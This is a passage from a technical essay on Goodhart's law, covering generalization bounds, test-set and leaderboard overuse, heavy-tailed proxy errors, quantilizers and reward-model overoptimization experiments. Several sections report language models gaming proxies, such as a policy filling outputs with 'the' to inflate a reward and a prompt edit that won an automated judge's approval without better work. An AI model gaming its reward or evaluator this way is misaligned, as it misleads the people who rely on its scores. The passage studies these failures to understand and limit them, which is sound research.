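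In the hiring example, *τ* is 10. The next table shows the winner's expected gain in true performance and expected error for tests of different quality:

| Standard deviation of test error | Value gained, 10 applicants | Error, 10 applicants | Value gained, 1,000 applicants | Error, 1,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 | 3 | 29 | 7 |
| 10 | 11 | 11 | 23 | 23 |
| 20 | 7 | 28 | 14 | 58 |

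Going from ten applicants to a thousand roughly doubles the error, whichever test the employer uses, but it also roughly doubles the value gained. The employer does better with the larger pool even with the worst test, so this is Goodhart divergence without overoptimization.

The error in each row is the optimizer's curse, which Russo and Zou discuss under the name "Winner's Curse". An employer who knows *τ* and *σ* can correct for it by shrinking every score towards the average by the same factor. This gives an unbiased forecast of the winner's performance, but it doesn't change who wins, because the scores stay in the same order.

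The KL bound overstates the error here because some of the selection was for real ability. With a thousand applicants and *σ* = 10, *K* is 5.9 nats and the bound is 34 points, but the actual error is 23. Mutual information measures only how much the choice depends on luck. In a very large pool, it is a fraction *σ*²/(*τ*² + *σ*²) of *K*. That fraction is half in this case, which gives a bound of 24 points. Russo and Zou simulated a simpler case in which only one of 1,000 options had a real advantage. As they raised that advantage from 1 to 4 standard deviations of the error, the choice became more predictable, and both the mutual information and the bias fell.

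The split assumes bell curves, but a weaker conclusion requires only that error be independent of true value. In that case, selecting for a high score never gives a lower expected true value than choosing at random. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* leaves the proof as an exercise.

Without independence, selection can do harm even if every option's score is right on average and the errors have thin tails. In Arbital's example of ten actions, choosing at random loses $5 on average, but choosing the highest estimate loses about $17. The KL bound still holds, but the worst options have the noisiest scores, so they are more likely to get the highest score. Shrinking would help here, because someone who knew how noisy each estimate was would shrink the noisier ones more, which would change which action ranks first.

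## Evidence from overfitting: large models and reused test sets

When a proxy is a score on a finite set of examples, researchers can measure its error by scoring the same model on new examples. They can then compare the actual gaps between the two scores with the gaps that capacity and bits predict.

### Networks that can fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained image classifiers on two versions of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. One version had the correct labels. In the other, every label was random, so there was nothing to learn. A network with 1.65 million parameters and no explicit regularization gave these results:

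| Labels | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 86% | 14 points |
| Random | 100% | 10% | 90 points |

The network, the training algorithm and its settings were the same in both runs. Any measure that depends only on the hypothesis class therefore has the same value for both, even though the gap was 14 points in one and 90 in the other. Because the network can fit random labels perfectly, its Rademacher complexity should be close to the maximum of 1, which gives no useful bound. The result was similar on ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, where a network matched 95% of about a million random labels.

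A learner limited to simple functions would have scored badly on the randomly labelled training images, as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out. A defender of capacity therefore can't explain the result by saying that gradient descent reaches only a small, simple part of the class. Regularization doesn't explain it either, since penalizing large parameters and training on randomly cropped images only raised the network's accuracy on new images from 86% to 89%.

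A network can take more information from random labels than from correct ones. A random label from ten equally likely categories carries 3.32 bits, so a network that reproduces 50,000 of them must contain about 166,000 bits about them. A network trained on correct labels can infer many of them from patterns in other images, so it may need far fewer bits. For the random labels, the mutual-information bound allows a gap of 107 percentage points between training and test accuracy, and the actual gap was 90.

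Capacity also fails to predict how error on new data changes as models grow. Capacity rises with model size, but in many experiments the error first falls, then rises to a peak near the size at which the model can just fit every training example, and then falls again, a pattern called *double descent*. Sohl-Dickstein's models with 4, 10 and 10,000 parameters illustrate its three stages. A model with just enough parameters has only one way to fit the data, which may swing widely between the points, while a much larger model has many ways, and training tends to find a smooth one. Zhang and colleagues show a simple version of this tendency in linear models, where gradient descent finds a solution with small parameters.

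### Counting information instead of parameters

*Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) estimated how much information it takes to specify a trained network. Dziugaite and Roy trained networks on 55,000 images of handwritten digits to distinguish 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They then replaced each trained parameter with a bell curve of possible values and adjusted the curves to limit both the training error and the KL divergence from a prior centred on the network's random starting point. If a parameter can vary widely without harming the results, specifying it takes little information.

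A PAC-Bayes bound then gave a limit on the error of a network with parameters drawn from those curves:

| | Real labels | Random labels | Real labels, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 471,000 | 472,000 | 2.4 million |
| VC dimension (upper bound) | 26 million | 26 million | 187 million |
| KL divergence (nats) | 5,144 | 201,131 | 8,558 |
| Error on training images | 2.8% | 11.2% | 2.9% |
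| Error on new images | 3.4% | 50.3% | 3.5% |
| Bound on error | 16.1% | over 100% | 22.3% |

The first two networks are almost the same size, but the one trained on random labels needed 39 times as much information. The larger network had five times as many parameters as the first, but needed only 1.7 times as much information and made about the same number of errors.

KL divergence therefore distinguishes cases that capacity cannot, but the bound it gives is much larger than the actual gap. With real labels, the smaller network's gap was about 0.6 percentage points, and the bound was 13. One reason is that KL divergence counts everything the network learned, including real differences between digits, just as it counted selection for real ability in the hiring example.

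Later researchers applied the same idea to language models by counting the bits needed to write a model down. If a model's shortest description in some fixed code is *L* bits long, the model can be given a prior probability of 2<sup>−*L*</sup>, and *L* replaces the KL divergence in the bound. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) credits Lotfi and colleagues with the first useful bounds of this kind, in 2024. Those bounds treated each document as one example, and the models had hundreds of times more parameters than there were documents. Lotfi and colleagues therefore had to compress the models more than a hundredfold, which ruined the models' performance. A later paper by the same group treated each token (a word or part of a word) as an example instead.

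Finzi and colleagues improved the token-level bound. They measure a model's loss as the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. In a typical case, with 20 training tokens per parameter and 3 bits to store each parameter, their bound implies that the loss on new text exceeds the training loss by at most about 1.8 nats per token. The training loss is about 2 nats, and guessing at random among 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 11. The bound therefore rules out pure memorization, but the model could still give tokens in new text, on average, one-sixth the probability it gave tokens in its training text. Finzi and colleagues describe the actual gap as extremely small when models see their data only a few times.

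*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest current bounds. It trains a "student" model on text that the student itself generates, using a "teacher" model trained on real data to select the samples. Anyone with the untrained student and the same random-number generator can reproduce the trained student from a list of the selections. The number of bits needed to record each selection is roughly the KL divergence between teacher and student, so it is small when the two models already make similar predictions.

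Qiu and colleagues encode models with billions of parameters in about 1 bit per parameter. With that figure, the bound in the earlier example falls from 1.8 nats to about 0.7. This is still far above the actual gap, partly because the code includes information that the student learned early and later forgot. But the code length changes in the right direction with model size and training. Larger models need fewer bits to reach the same loss, despite having more parameters. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, its parameter count stayed fixed but its code grew, and the bound correctly predicted increasing overfitting.

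Researchers have also applied these bounds to changes made to a model after its main training. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) counts only the bits needed to describe how further training changed the model, regardless of how the algorithm found that change. For prompts, the finite-class bound can be very loose. There are about 2<sup>1561</sup> possible prompts of 100 tokens, so with 1,000 test questions, the bound allows a gap of 74 percentage points. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) argues that a more informative prior over prompts can give a tighter bound.

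### Many models, one test set

Even if nobody trains on a test set, people who keep the models that do well on it are selecting for scores that are too high by chance. The risk of overfitting is greater if they also use earlier results to design the next model.

Suppose someone submits 1,000 sets of random guesses to a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions. The best set will be right on about 51.6% of the questions. If the person instead reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50% and then takes a majority vote of all 1,000 sets, the vote will be right on about 60%, although it would do no better than chance on new questions. Choosing the best set uses about 10 bits of information from the test, while the vote uses up to 1,000 bits, one for each set. The mutual-information bound allows gaps of 1.9 and 19 percentage points between accuracy on the test and accuracy on new questions,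 and the actual gaps are 1.6 and 10. The number of submissions can't explain the difference, because it is about the same in both cases.

Tens of thousands of papers have used ImageNet, so many researchers suspected that reported progress was partly overfitting of this kind. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested this by building new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as possible. Accuracy fell on the new images, by as much as 10 to 15 percentage points according to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021).

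The results suggest that reusing the test set was not the main cause of the drop. If researchers had been selecting models that did well on the old test by luck, improvements on that test should have shrunk on the new one. Instead, each point gained on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one, and the models stayed in almost the same order. The 2019 study concludes that the new images were slightly harder. Arora and Zhang add that models designed before ImageNet existed show a comparable drop. They also cite a study of about a hundred competitions on the Kaggle website, where the new test data came from the same source as the old, which found little overfitting.

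The effect is small partly because the models make similar mistakes. If two models are both right or both wrong on 85% of 50,000 images, the difference in their accuracy has a standard deviation of about 0.17 points due to chance. If they were each 75% accurate and made independent mistakes, it would be 0.27 points. Because the models are so similar, the effective number of options is much smaller than the number of models. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) finds, in theory and in experiments, that such similarity lets researchers reuse a test set for longer.

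Arora and Zhang give another explanation, based on description length. They imagine an expert who knows everything published before the test set existed but nothing published since. A model's description length is the number of bits needed to tell this expert how to reproduce it. An old technique needs only a short instruction, such as "train with momentum 0.9", but a newer one needs a full explanation, because it may have become popular by doing well on this test set. The trained parameters add no bits, since the expert can train a similar network from any random starting point.

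By this count, ResNet-152, an image classifier with tens of millions of parameters, needs only 426 to 1,032 bits, depending on how one counts English text and whether the expert already knows about an influential 2012 network. Its error rate on 50,000 ImageNet images was 4.49%, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the model's top five. Arora and Zhang's bound puts its true error at no more than 7.39% using the lower bit count, or 9.49% using the higher one, so reusing the test set could have lowered the measured error by at most 2.9 or 5.0 percentage points. The bound doesn't cover new images that are harder than the old ones.

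### Private variants on a leaderboard

On the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, people vote for the better of two anonymous answers to their question, and the votes determine each language model's score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there shortly before it released Llama 4. A developer that tests many variants and publishes only the highest-scoring one is doing best-of-*n* sampling.

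For 27 variants, the best-of-*n* formula gives a KL divergence of 3.4 bits. According to Singh and colleagues, 3,000 votes leave a score with a standard error of about 6.3 points. If the variants are equally good and their errors are independent, the predicted inflation is as follows:

| Variants tested | KL divergence (bits) | Bound from KL divergence (points) | Expected inflation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
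| 27 | 3.4 | 13.7 | 12.7 |
| 50 | 4.2 | 15.4 | 14.3 |

Singh and colleagues had no access to the final scores of Meta's private variants, so they could not measure the inflation and compare it with the first row. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, reported an inflation of about 11 points for 50 variants. Singh and colleagues estimated 17.7 because they treat the upper bound *σ*√(2 ln *N*) as the expected value. They also submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the 17-point difference is unsurprising.

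Singh and colleagues also ran simulations in which the variants differed in quality, and the gains were much larger. Their main text gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants, but their summary of findings mentions 100 points for ten. An unsigned technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that these gains mix real differences between variants with random errors, and that finding the best variant is part of what a benchmark is for.

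The objection is sound. Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, as in one of Singh and colleagues' examples. The best of 27 would then lead the average variant by about 42 points, of which about 38 would be real and 4 would be luck. New votes after the selection would remove the luck. Arena said that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes.

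However, new votes would not remove errors caused by voters' tastes. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on more data from the leaderboard, its win rate on a set of similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its accuracy on a general knowledge test barely changed. Arena replied that the result is weak evidence about its leaderboard, because the questions came from a fixed set and an automated judge picked the winners. Even so, a model's true score on the leaderboard may be a poor measure of its quality elsewhere.

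On leaderboards where every model answers the same questions, variants of one model also tend to share errors. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate that testing 27 related variants can be equivalent to 5 to 19 independent attempts, or 1.2 to 2.9 bits. The number depends on how the leaderboard combines its scores. In one family of models, the correlation between variants was 0.90 when they pooled all the questions but 0.46 when they averaged two tests with equal weight. The smaller test had only 1,319 questions, so its scores were noisier and accounted for 91% of the random variation in the average.

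Selection isn't always the main problem. Yang and Chen found that 391 of 394 pairs of neighbouring models on another leaderboard differed by too little to be statistically convincing, even assuming no hidden variants. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) adds that sorting a leaderboard favours lucky models even if each developer submits only one.

### How close the predictions came

Raw capacity did worst, because it gave the same value for networks with very different gaps and rose as the gap shrank in the later stage of double descent. Information did better, since it was higher for random labels and rose as a language model trained repeatedly on the same data. But the best available estimates overstated the gap, by a factor of about 20 for the digit network.

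The effective number of options gave the closest prediction. It predicted 14 points of inflation for 50 leaderboard variants, compared with Arena's figure of 11. That case was unusually simple because the list of options was short and the errors roughly followed a bell curve. Making the same calculation for a neural network would require knowing how the errors of all the functions it might have learned are related.

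## Heavy-tailed and concentrated errors: when neither number is enough

When errors follow a bell curve, as they roughly did on the leaderboard, very large ones almost never occur. With a different kind of error, the same number of bits in a space of the same size can have a very different result. The result depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger, and on whether the search is likely to reach the options with the largest errors.

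### Light and heavy tails

An error *X* is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially. More exactly, e<sup>*tx*</sup>*P*(*X* > *x*) must grow without limit as *x* increases, however small the positive number *t* is. Power laws meet this condition. Suppose the probability of an error above *x* is 1/*x*³, for any *x* of at least 1. The standard deviation is then about 0.9, close to that of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, but the extremes are very different. The table shows the size of error that only one option in 2<sup>*b*</sup> exceeds:

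| Bits (*b*) | Bell curve | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 10 |
| 20 | 4.8 | 102 |
| 30 | 6.0 | 1,024 |

With the bell curve, each extra point of error takes more bits than the last. Going from 4 to 5 takes 6.8 bits, and going from 5 to 6 takes 8.2. With the power law, the number of bits per extra point shrinks, from about 1 between 4 and 5 to 0.04 between 100 and 101.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* uses this difference to explain why selection sometimes stops working. A high score usually comes from the most likely combination of value and error that could produce it. When both followed bell curves, a 6-point lead was far more likely to come from a mixture than from error alone. If true value still follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 but error follows the power law, an error of at least 6 has a probability of one in 216. The probability of a value at least 3 points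 above average together with an error of at least 3 is only about one in 20,000. An option with a 6-point lead therefore probably has an ordinary true value and a huge error.

As selection gets stronger, the winner's expected true value first rises and then falls back towards the baseline average. The post calls this "catastrophic Goodhart", because in the limit the search does no better than a random draw. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that it happens when error is independent of true value and has a heavy, reasonably regular tail that is heavier than true value's by more than a linear factor. They also prove that if the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and true value has no upper limit, expected true value grows without limit.

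Exponential errors lie on the boundary between the two cases. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider a goal that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, plus an exponential error. Once the bar is above 1, every option needs some error to pass it. Raising the bar further cuts every option's chance of passing by the same factor. The mix of good and bad options above the bar therefore stays the same, and the expected goal stays level even as the proxy keeps rising.

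Their results also show how much the shape of the tail can matter when the proxy looks excellent. Suppose the error's standard deviation is 1/256 of the goal's, which makes the correlation between proxy and goal about 0.99999. The amount of selection it takes to break that correlation among the surviving options is roughly as follows:

| Goal | Error | Bits of selection |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Bell curve | 47,000 |
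| Power law with a lighter tail than the error's | Power law | 22 |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law | 8 |

In the first row, the correlation fades but the goal keeps improving. In the other two, the correlation turns negative.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a cautious rule from the last kind of case. With a correlation of 0.9, selection should be no narrower than the top 49%, which is about 1 bit. With 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, or 2.8 bits. The rule is far too strict when errors follow a bell curve. It would forbid any selection using the hiring test, which had a correlation of only 0.71 with performance, yet the employer gained a great deal by picking the best of a thousand applicants.

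### High scores at almost no KL divergence

Developers often train a language model to earn high scores from a reward model, with a penalty for KL divergence from the original model. They hope the penalty will keep the outputs close to those the reward model scores reliably. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail completely. If the original model's outputs have heavy-tailed scores, some altered version of the model has an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

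The proof takes a little probability from ordinary outputs and moves it to outputs that score above some very high threshold. With the power-law error, each row of this table raises the average error by 15 points:

| Threshold | Baseline probability of exceeding it | New probability | KL divergence (bits) | Probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10<sup>−6</sup> | 0.1 | 1.5 | 10<sup>5</sup> |
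| 10,000 | 10<sup>−12</sup> | 0.001 | 0.028 | 10<sup>9</sup> |
| 1,000,000 | 10<sup>−18</sup> | 0.00001 | 0.0004 | 10<sup>13</sup> |

The KL divergence is roughly the new probability times the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old. From the first row to the last, the logarithm grows from 17 bits to 43, but the probability shrinks by a factor of 10,000, so the divergence falls. Under the thin-tailed bound, a divergence of 0.028 bits could have raised the average error by at most 0.2 standard deviations.

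True value hardly changes. In the last row, all but one output in 100,000 are ordinary. The exception has an enormous error, but if error is independent of true value, it is no better on average than the rest.

The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues therefore tested this by training a small language model, using a reward model's score as the true value. To form the proxy, they added a heavy-tailed bonus that depended on how often "the" appeared. They adjusted the KL penalty automatically to hold the divergence near a low target. Midway through training, the outputs were still reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later they consisted largely of "the", and the proxy score passed a billion. They note that limiting the size of the rewards would have prevented this.

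They also simulated best-of-*n* sampling with up to 65,536 draws, repeating each case 100 times. True value had twice the standard deviation of the error, except in one case where the error's standard deviation was infinite. With bell-curve errors, true value rose throughout. In five of the six cases with moderately heavy-tailed errors, it peaked, usually between 100 and 1,000 draws, and then fell. In the sixth, it peaked near the end of the range. With the extremely heavy-tailed error, it never rose much above the baseline.

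A thousand draws give 8.5 bits of KL divergence in all of these cases. Doubling the number of draws again would have helped in some and done harm in others.

Kwa and colleagues' tests of two real reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, were more reassuring. The larger model's scores for 16,000 outputs from a chat model roughly followed a bell curve, as did the smaller model's scores for 30,000 random strings of tokens. The larger model's scores for random strings were harder to classify.

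Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also used an algorithm that searches directly for high-scoring strings. The best string it found scored only about 1.9 points above the chat model's average. That string is so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would take about 19 bits, and doing so would raise the average score by only 0.02 points. The search found no enormous errors reachable with few bits, the kind the theorem requires, but it covered only a tiny part of the more than 10<sup>2000</sup> possible strings. Light-tailed scores also suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

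Capping the proxy would rule out unlimited scores, but it can introduce a new error if true value is itself heavy-tailed. For example, if developers capped the rewards and penalties of a stock-trading system, a large loss and a ruinous one would receive the same penalty.

### Errors that depend on true value

Other researchers have measured overoptimization with reward models, and light-tailed, independent errors would not produce it. Kwa and colleagues think it happens because error and true value are related. In their example, true value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy scores options within 1 point of average with a bell-curve error of standard deviation 2, and it scores all other options exactly.

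The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value, but the winner's expected true value never exceeds 1, however strong the selection. An exceptional option can score 6 only if it is worth 6, which happens about once in a billion draws, while an ordinary option with a lucky error scores 6 about once in a thousand draws.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence more generally. If value and error follow bell curves with standard deviations *τ* and *σ* and have covariance *c*, a winner whose score is *s* above average has an expected gain in true value of

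$$\frac{\tau^2+c}{\tau^2+\sigma^2+2c}\,s.$$

With *c* = 0, this is the split between value and error given earlier. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that true value keeps growing as long as it varies more than the error does. If the error varies more, the result can reverse. Suppose performance has a standard deviation of 10 and test error one of 20. If they are independent, each extra point of score raises performance by 0.2 points on average. If the test tends to overrate weak applicants, with a correlation of −0.75 between error and performance, each extra point of score lowers performance by 0.25 points on average, so overoptimization starts from the first bit even without heavy tails.

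In their heavy-tailed example, true value averages 1 and is never negative, and the options with the lowest true values tend to have the largest errors. Among options that score above *m*, expected true value falls towards zero as *m* rises. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, because a lighter tail here means that a given large error comes from an even worse option.

Measured in bits, however, each extra bit of selection halves expected true value, whatever the weight of the tail. This is because the share of options scoring above *m* shrinks in the same proportion as their expected true value. Bits predict the harm very well here, but only because the example ties errors to values in a particular way.

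Knowing the average error and its spread at every level of true value would still not be enough to predict the effect of selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the errors average zero and have the same standard deviation at every level, but the worst options have the heaviest tails. Strong enough selection then makes the expected true value of the selected option fall without limit.

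### Capping the probability ratio

The probability ratios in the table of tiny KL divergences were enormous. Limiting that ratio directly gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the shape of the tail. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method that does this, summarized in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). A *quantilizer* ranks actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction *q* of a baseline distribution, such as the actions a person might take. An employer who hires a random member of the top quarter is a quantilizer with *q* = 1/4.

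No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the baseline. Write *q* as 2<sup>−*b*</sup>, and let *c*(*a*) be any cost that is never negative, whether or not anyone has thought to measure it. Then

$$\sum_a P(a)\,c(a) \le 2^b \sum_a D(a)\,c(a),$$

where *D* is the baseline and *P* the quantilizer's distribution. Picking from the top 10% therefore multiplies any expected cost by at most 10, and picking from the top 1% by at most 100. If one baseline action in a million causes a disaster, the risk with the top 1% is at most one in 10,000.

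For a quantilizer, the KL divergence is also *b* bits, but limiting KL divergence to *b* bits is a much weaker safeguard than limiting the probability ratio to *b* bits. In the second row of the earlier table, a KL divergence of 0.028 bits is enough to raise the average error from 1.5 to 16.5. A limit of 0.028 bits on the probability ratio would allow the average error to rise by at most 2%. Best-of-*n* sampling also limits the ratio, because *n* draws can make an output at most *n* times as likely. It therefore cannot do what the theorem describes, which explains why true value in the simulations declined over hundreds of draws rather than all at once.

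*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) sets out Taylor's proof that no other strategy gives a better guarantee against hidden costs of this kind. If a strategy makes one action much more likely than the baseline does, all the hidden cost might lie in that action. The forum post *when to use quantilization* applies this to systems that maximize the proxy minus a penalty for unusual actions. Such a system tends to settle on a single action. In a continuous space, that action has a baseline probability of zero, so the expected cost has no limit.

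The guarantee is often loose. With the power-law error, the top 2<sup>−10</sup> of options have an average error of 15, which is ten times the baseline average, while the guarantee allows 1,024 times. The guarantee also weakens when a system makes many decisions. Ten successive choices from the top 1% could make a particular sequence 10<sup>20</sup> times as likely. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

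Carey shows that the guarantee also fails if the unmeasured part of the goal can be either extremely good or extremely bad. Its average in the baseline may then be small because huge gains and losses cancel out, and selection may keep only the losses. In that case, only imitating the baseline is safe.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed proxies. In one, the proxy for a hopping robot was how far it leaned forward, and a system trained to maximize it leaned and fell over. Quantilizers beat the maximizer on true performance in all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot, when they copied the top 1% of human demonstrations. In the other two tasks, they did somewhat worse than imitation. The quantilizers learned from a limited number of demonstrations, so they only approximated the distribution the guarantee covers.

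### Where the exploit is

Suppose that one in 2<sup>20</sup> of a language model's outputs (about one in a million) fools the scorer into giving top marks. Best-of-*n* sampling returns such an output whenever at least one of the *n* draws produces it, which has a probability of 1 − (1 − 2<sup>−20</sup>)<sup>*n*</sup>. The table compares this exploit with a more common one:

| Draws | KL divergence (bits) | Exploit with probability 2<sup>−10</sup> | Exploit with probability 2<sup>−20</sup> |
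|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 1% | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 8.5 | 62% | 0.1% |
| 2<sup>20</sup> | 18.6 | almost 100% | 63% |

The formula doesn't include the number of possible outputs, so the result is the same whether the model could produce 2<sup>30</sup> different outputs or 2<sup>1000</sup>. The number of bits is informative only when compared with the exploit's baseline probability. In the hiring example, one applicant in 200 was a cheat, which put the cheats 7.6 bits from the baseline, between the 2.0 bits for ten applicants and the 8.5 bits for a thousand.

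Other kinds of search may not follow this table. An engineer who tries every design in a small space is certain to find an exploit if the space contains one. Gradient descent may find an exploit that sampling would never reach, or miss one nearby, depending on the slopes it follows.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, calculates how the location of an error changes the results in a model with only five possible outputs. The best output is worth 0.9 and has a baseline probability of 0.16. One proxy gives its highest scores to two poor outputs with baseline probabilities of 0.035 and 0.005. The other gives its highest score to a worthless output with a probability of 0.5. The true value of the best of *n* draws is as follows:

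| Draws | Rare outputs overrated | Common output overrated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

With the first proxy, moderate selection more than doubles true value, but stronger selection destroys it. With the second, any selection reduces true value, and the search can lose all of it while staying within 1 bit of the baseline.

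A smaller example from Wahi shows that the KL distance a search can cover doesn't determine how large an error it can reach. A system has three possible outputs, each with a baseline probability of 1/3. All three are worthless, but the proxy gives the second a score of 1. Two classes of policies each contain the baseline and one alternative. The alternative has probabilities 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15 in the first class, and 1/3, 0.4 and 4/15 in the second.

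| | First class | Second class |
|---|---|---|
| Number of policies | 2 | 2 |
| Largest KL divergence (nats) | 0.280 | 0.013 |
| Worst expected proxy error | 1/3 | 0.4 |

The first class reaches more than 20 times as far from the baseline but has a smaller worst error, because its unusual policy moves away from the overrated output. The two classes are the same size, so we can't identify the more dangerous one by counting options either.

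Wahi points out that when a larger class contains a smaller one, its worst error must be at least as great, because it includes every policy in the smaller class. The same reasoning applies to KL divergence if the search can use every distribution within its budget, since a budget of 2 bits allows everything that a budget of 1 bit does.

This ordering doesn't apply to two unrelated spaces of 10 and 20 bits, and it doesn't show how much worse the worst error gets or whether a search will find it. A search through the larger class may miss an exploit that a more direct method finds quickly in the smaller one.

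The size of a change to a system can be just as misleading. Wahi describes a production system in which a prompt edit raised an automated judge's approval rate for the system's explanations from 23% to 80%. The edit made the system use the judge's preferred vocabulary but did not change the system's precision at finding defects. A short instruction can change a model's behaviour a lot, so limiting the length of edits does not limit KL divergence.

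### Damage from a small change of direction

Causal failures may need very little optimization. In Manheim's example, someone wants to fill a cup with water. Overfilling it is an extremal failure, which happens only at high levels. But the person might also move the cup next to a wall, where it would catch more water, and break it against the wall. The new position need not be improbable, so a low number of bits doesn't rule out this failure.

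*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses geometry to explain another kind of failure, one that doesn't require random errors or heavy tails. The paper describes a policy by how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and the proxy and the true reward each increase steadily in a fixed direction. The angle between those directions measures how much the two rewards disagree.

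Suppose two numbers between 0 and 1, *x* and *y*, describe a policy. The proxy is *x* + 0.2*y* and the true reward is *x* − 0.5*y*, so the angle between their gradients is about 38°. The policy starts at the middle of the square, (0.5, 0.5), and training moves it in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. When it reaches the edge at *x* = 1, *y* has risen to 0.6 and the true reward has risen by 0.45. Only *y* can still increase, so training moves the policy along the edge to the corner. This raises the proxy by another 0.08 and lowers the true reward by 0.2.

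Karwowski and colleagues found that the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases in experiments on a range of small simulated environments. To stop training before the true reward falls, they derived a rule that ends it when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below a limit. The limit depends on the largest plausible angle between the two rewards. In the example, the gain drops from 1.02 to 0.2 at the edge, and the limit for 38° is 0.63, so training stops at the edge.

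The rule prevented every decline in the experiments, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It stops training early enough to prevent a decline under every true reward within the chosen angle, and for most of those rewards, further training would have helped. If the developers choose too small an angle, the rule may stop training too late to prevent a decline.

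## Experiments with reward models: varying the amount of optimization and the size of the model

Experiments with language models can vary the amount of optimization and the size of the model separately. Drawing more answers before keeping the best one raises the KL divergence without changing the model. Training a larger model on the same proxy gives the optimizer more functions to choose from. True value is hard to measure, because people would have to judge a huge number of answers.

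### A fixed model in place of human judges

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as true value. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. Gao and colleagues used most of these labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies. They then optimized a language model, called the *policy*, against each proxy, by best-of-*n* sampling or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the policy's gold score.

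With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

$$\text{best-of-}n:\ d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad \text{reinforcement learning}:\ d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The numbers *α* and *β* differ between the methods. Roughly, *α* measures the benefit of optimization and *β* measures how quickly it wears off. The formula for reinforcement learning breaks down near *d* = 0, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data from up to 1,000 draws, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000 draws, or about 10 nats.

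The formulas also imply different rates of decline. In best-of-*n*, the gain peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and falls to zero at *d* = *α*/*β*, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. In reinforcement learning, the gain falls to zero when the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal effects, because optimization produces answers unlike those that the reward model learned from.

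### Larger reward models and larger policies

Larger reward models, which have larger hypothesis classes, were better proxies and showed less overoptimization. As their size increased, *β* fell smoothly, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More preference data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* has since proposed a joint law for data and KL divergence.

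Varying the size of the policy tests the optimizer's own capacity more directly. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, using a reward model with 12 million parameters. Results were similar with a 3-billion-parameter reward model. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization. They had expected it to overoptimize faster, but the gold scores of both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same, so the fivefold increase in policy size made little difference to Goodhart divergence.

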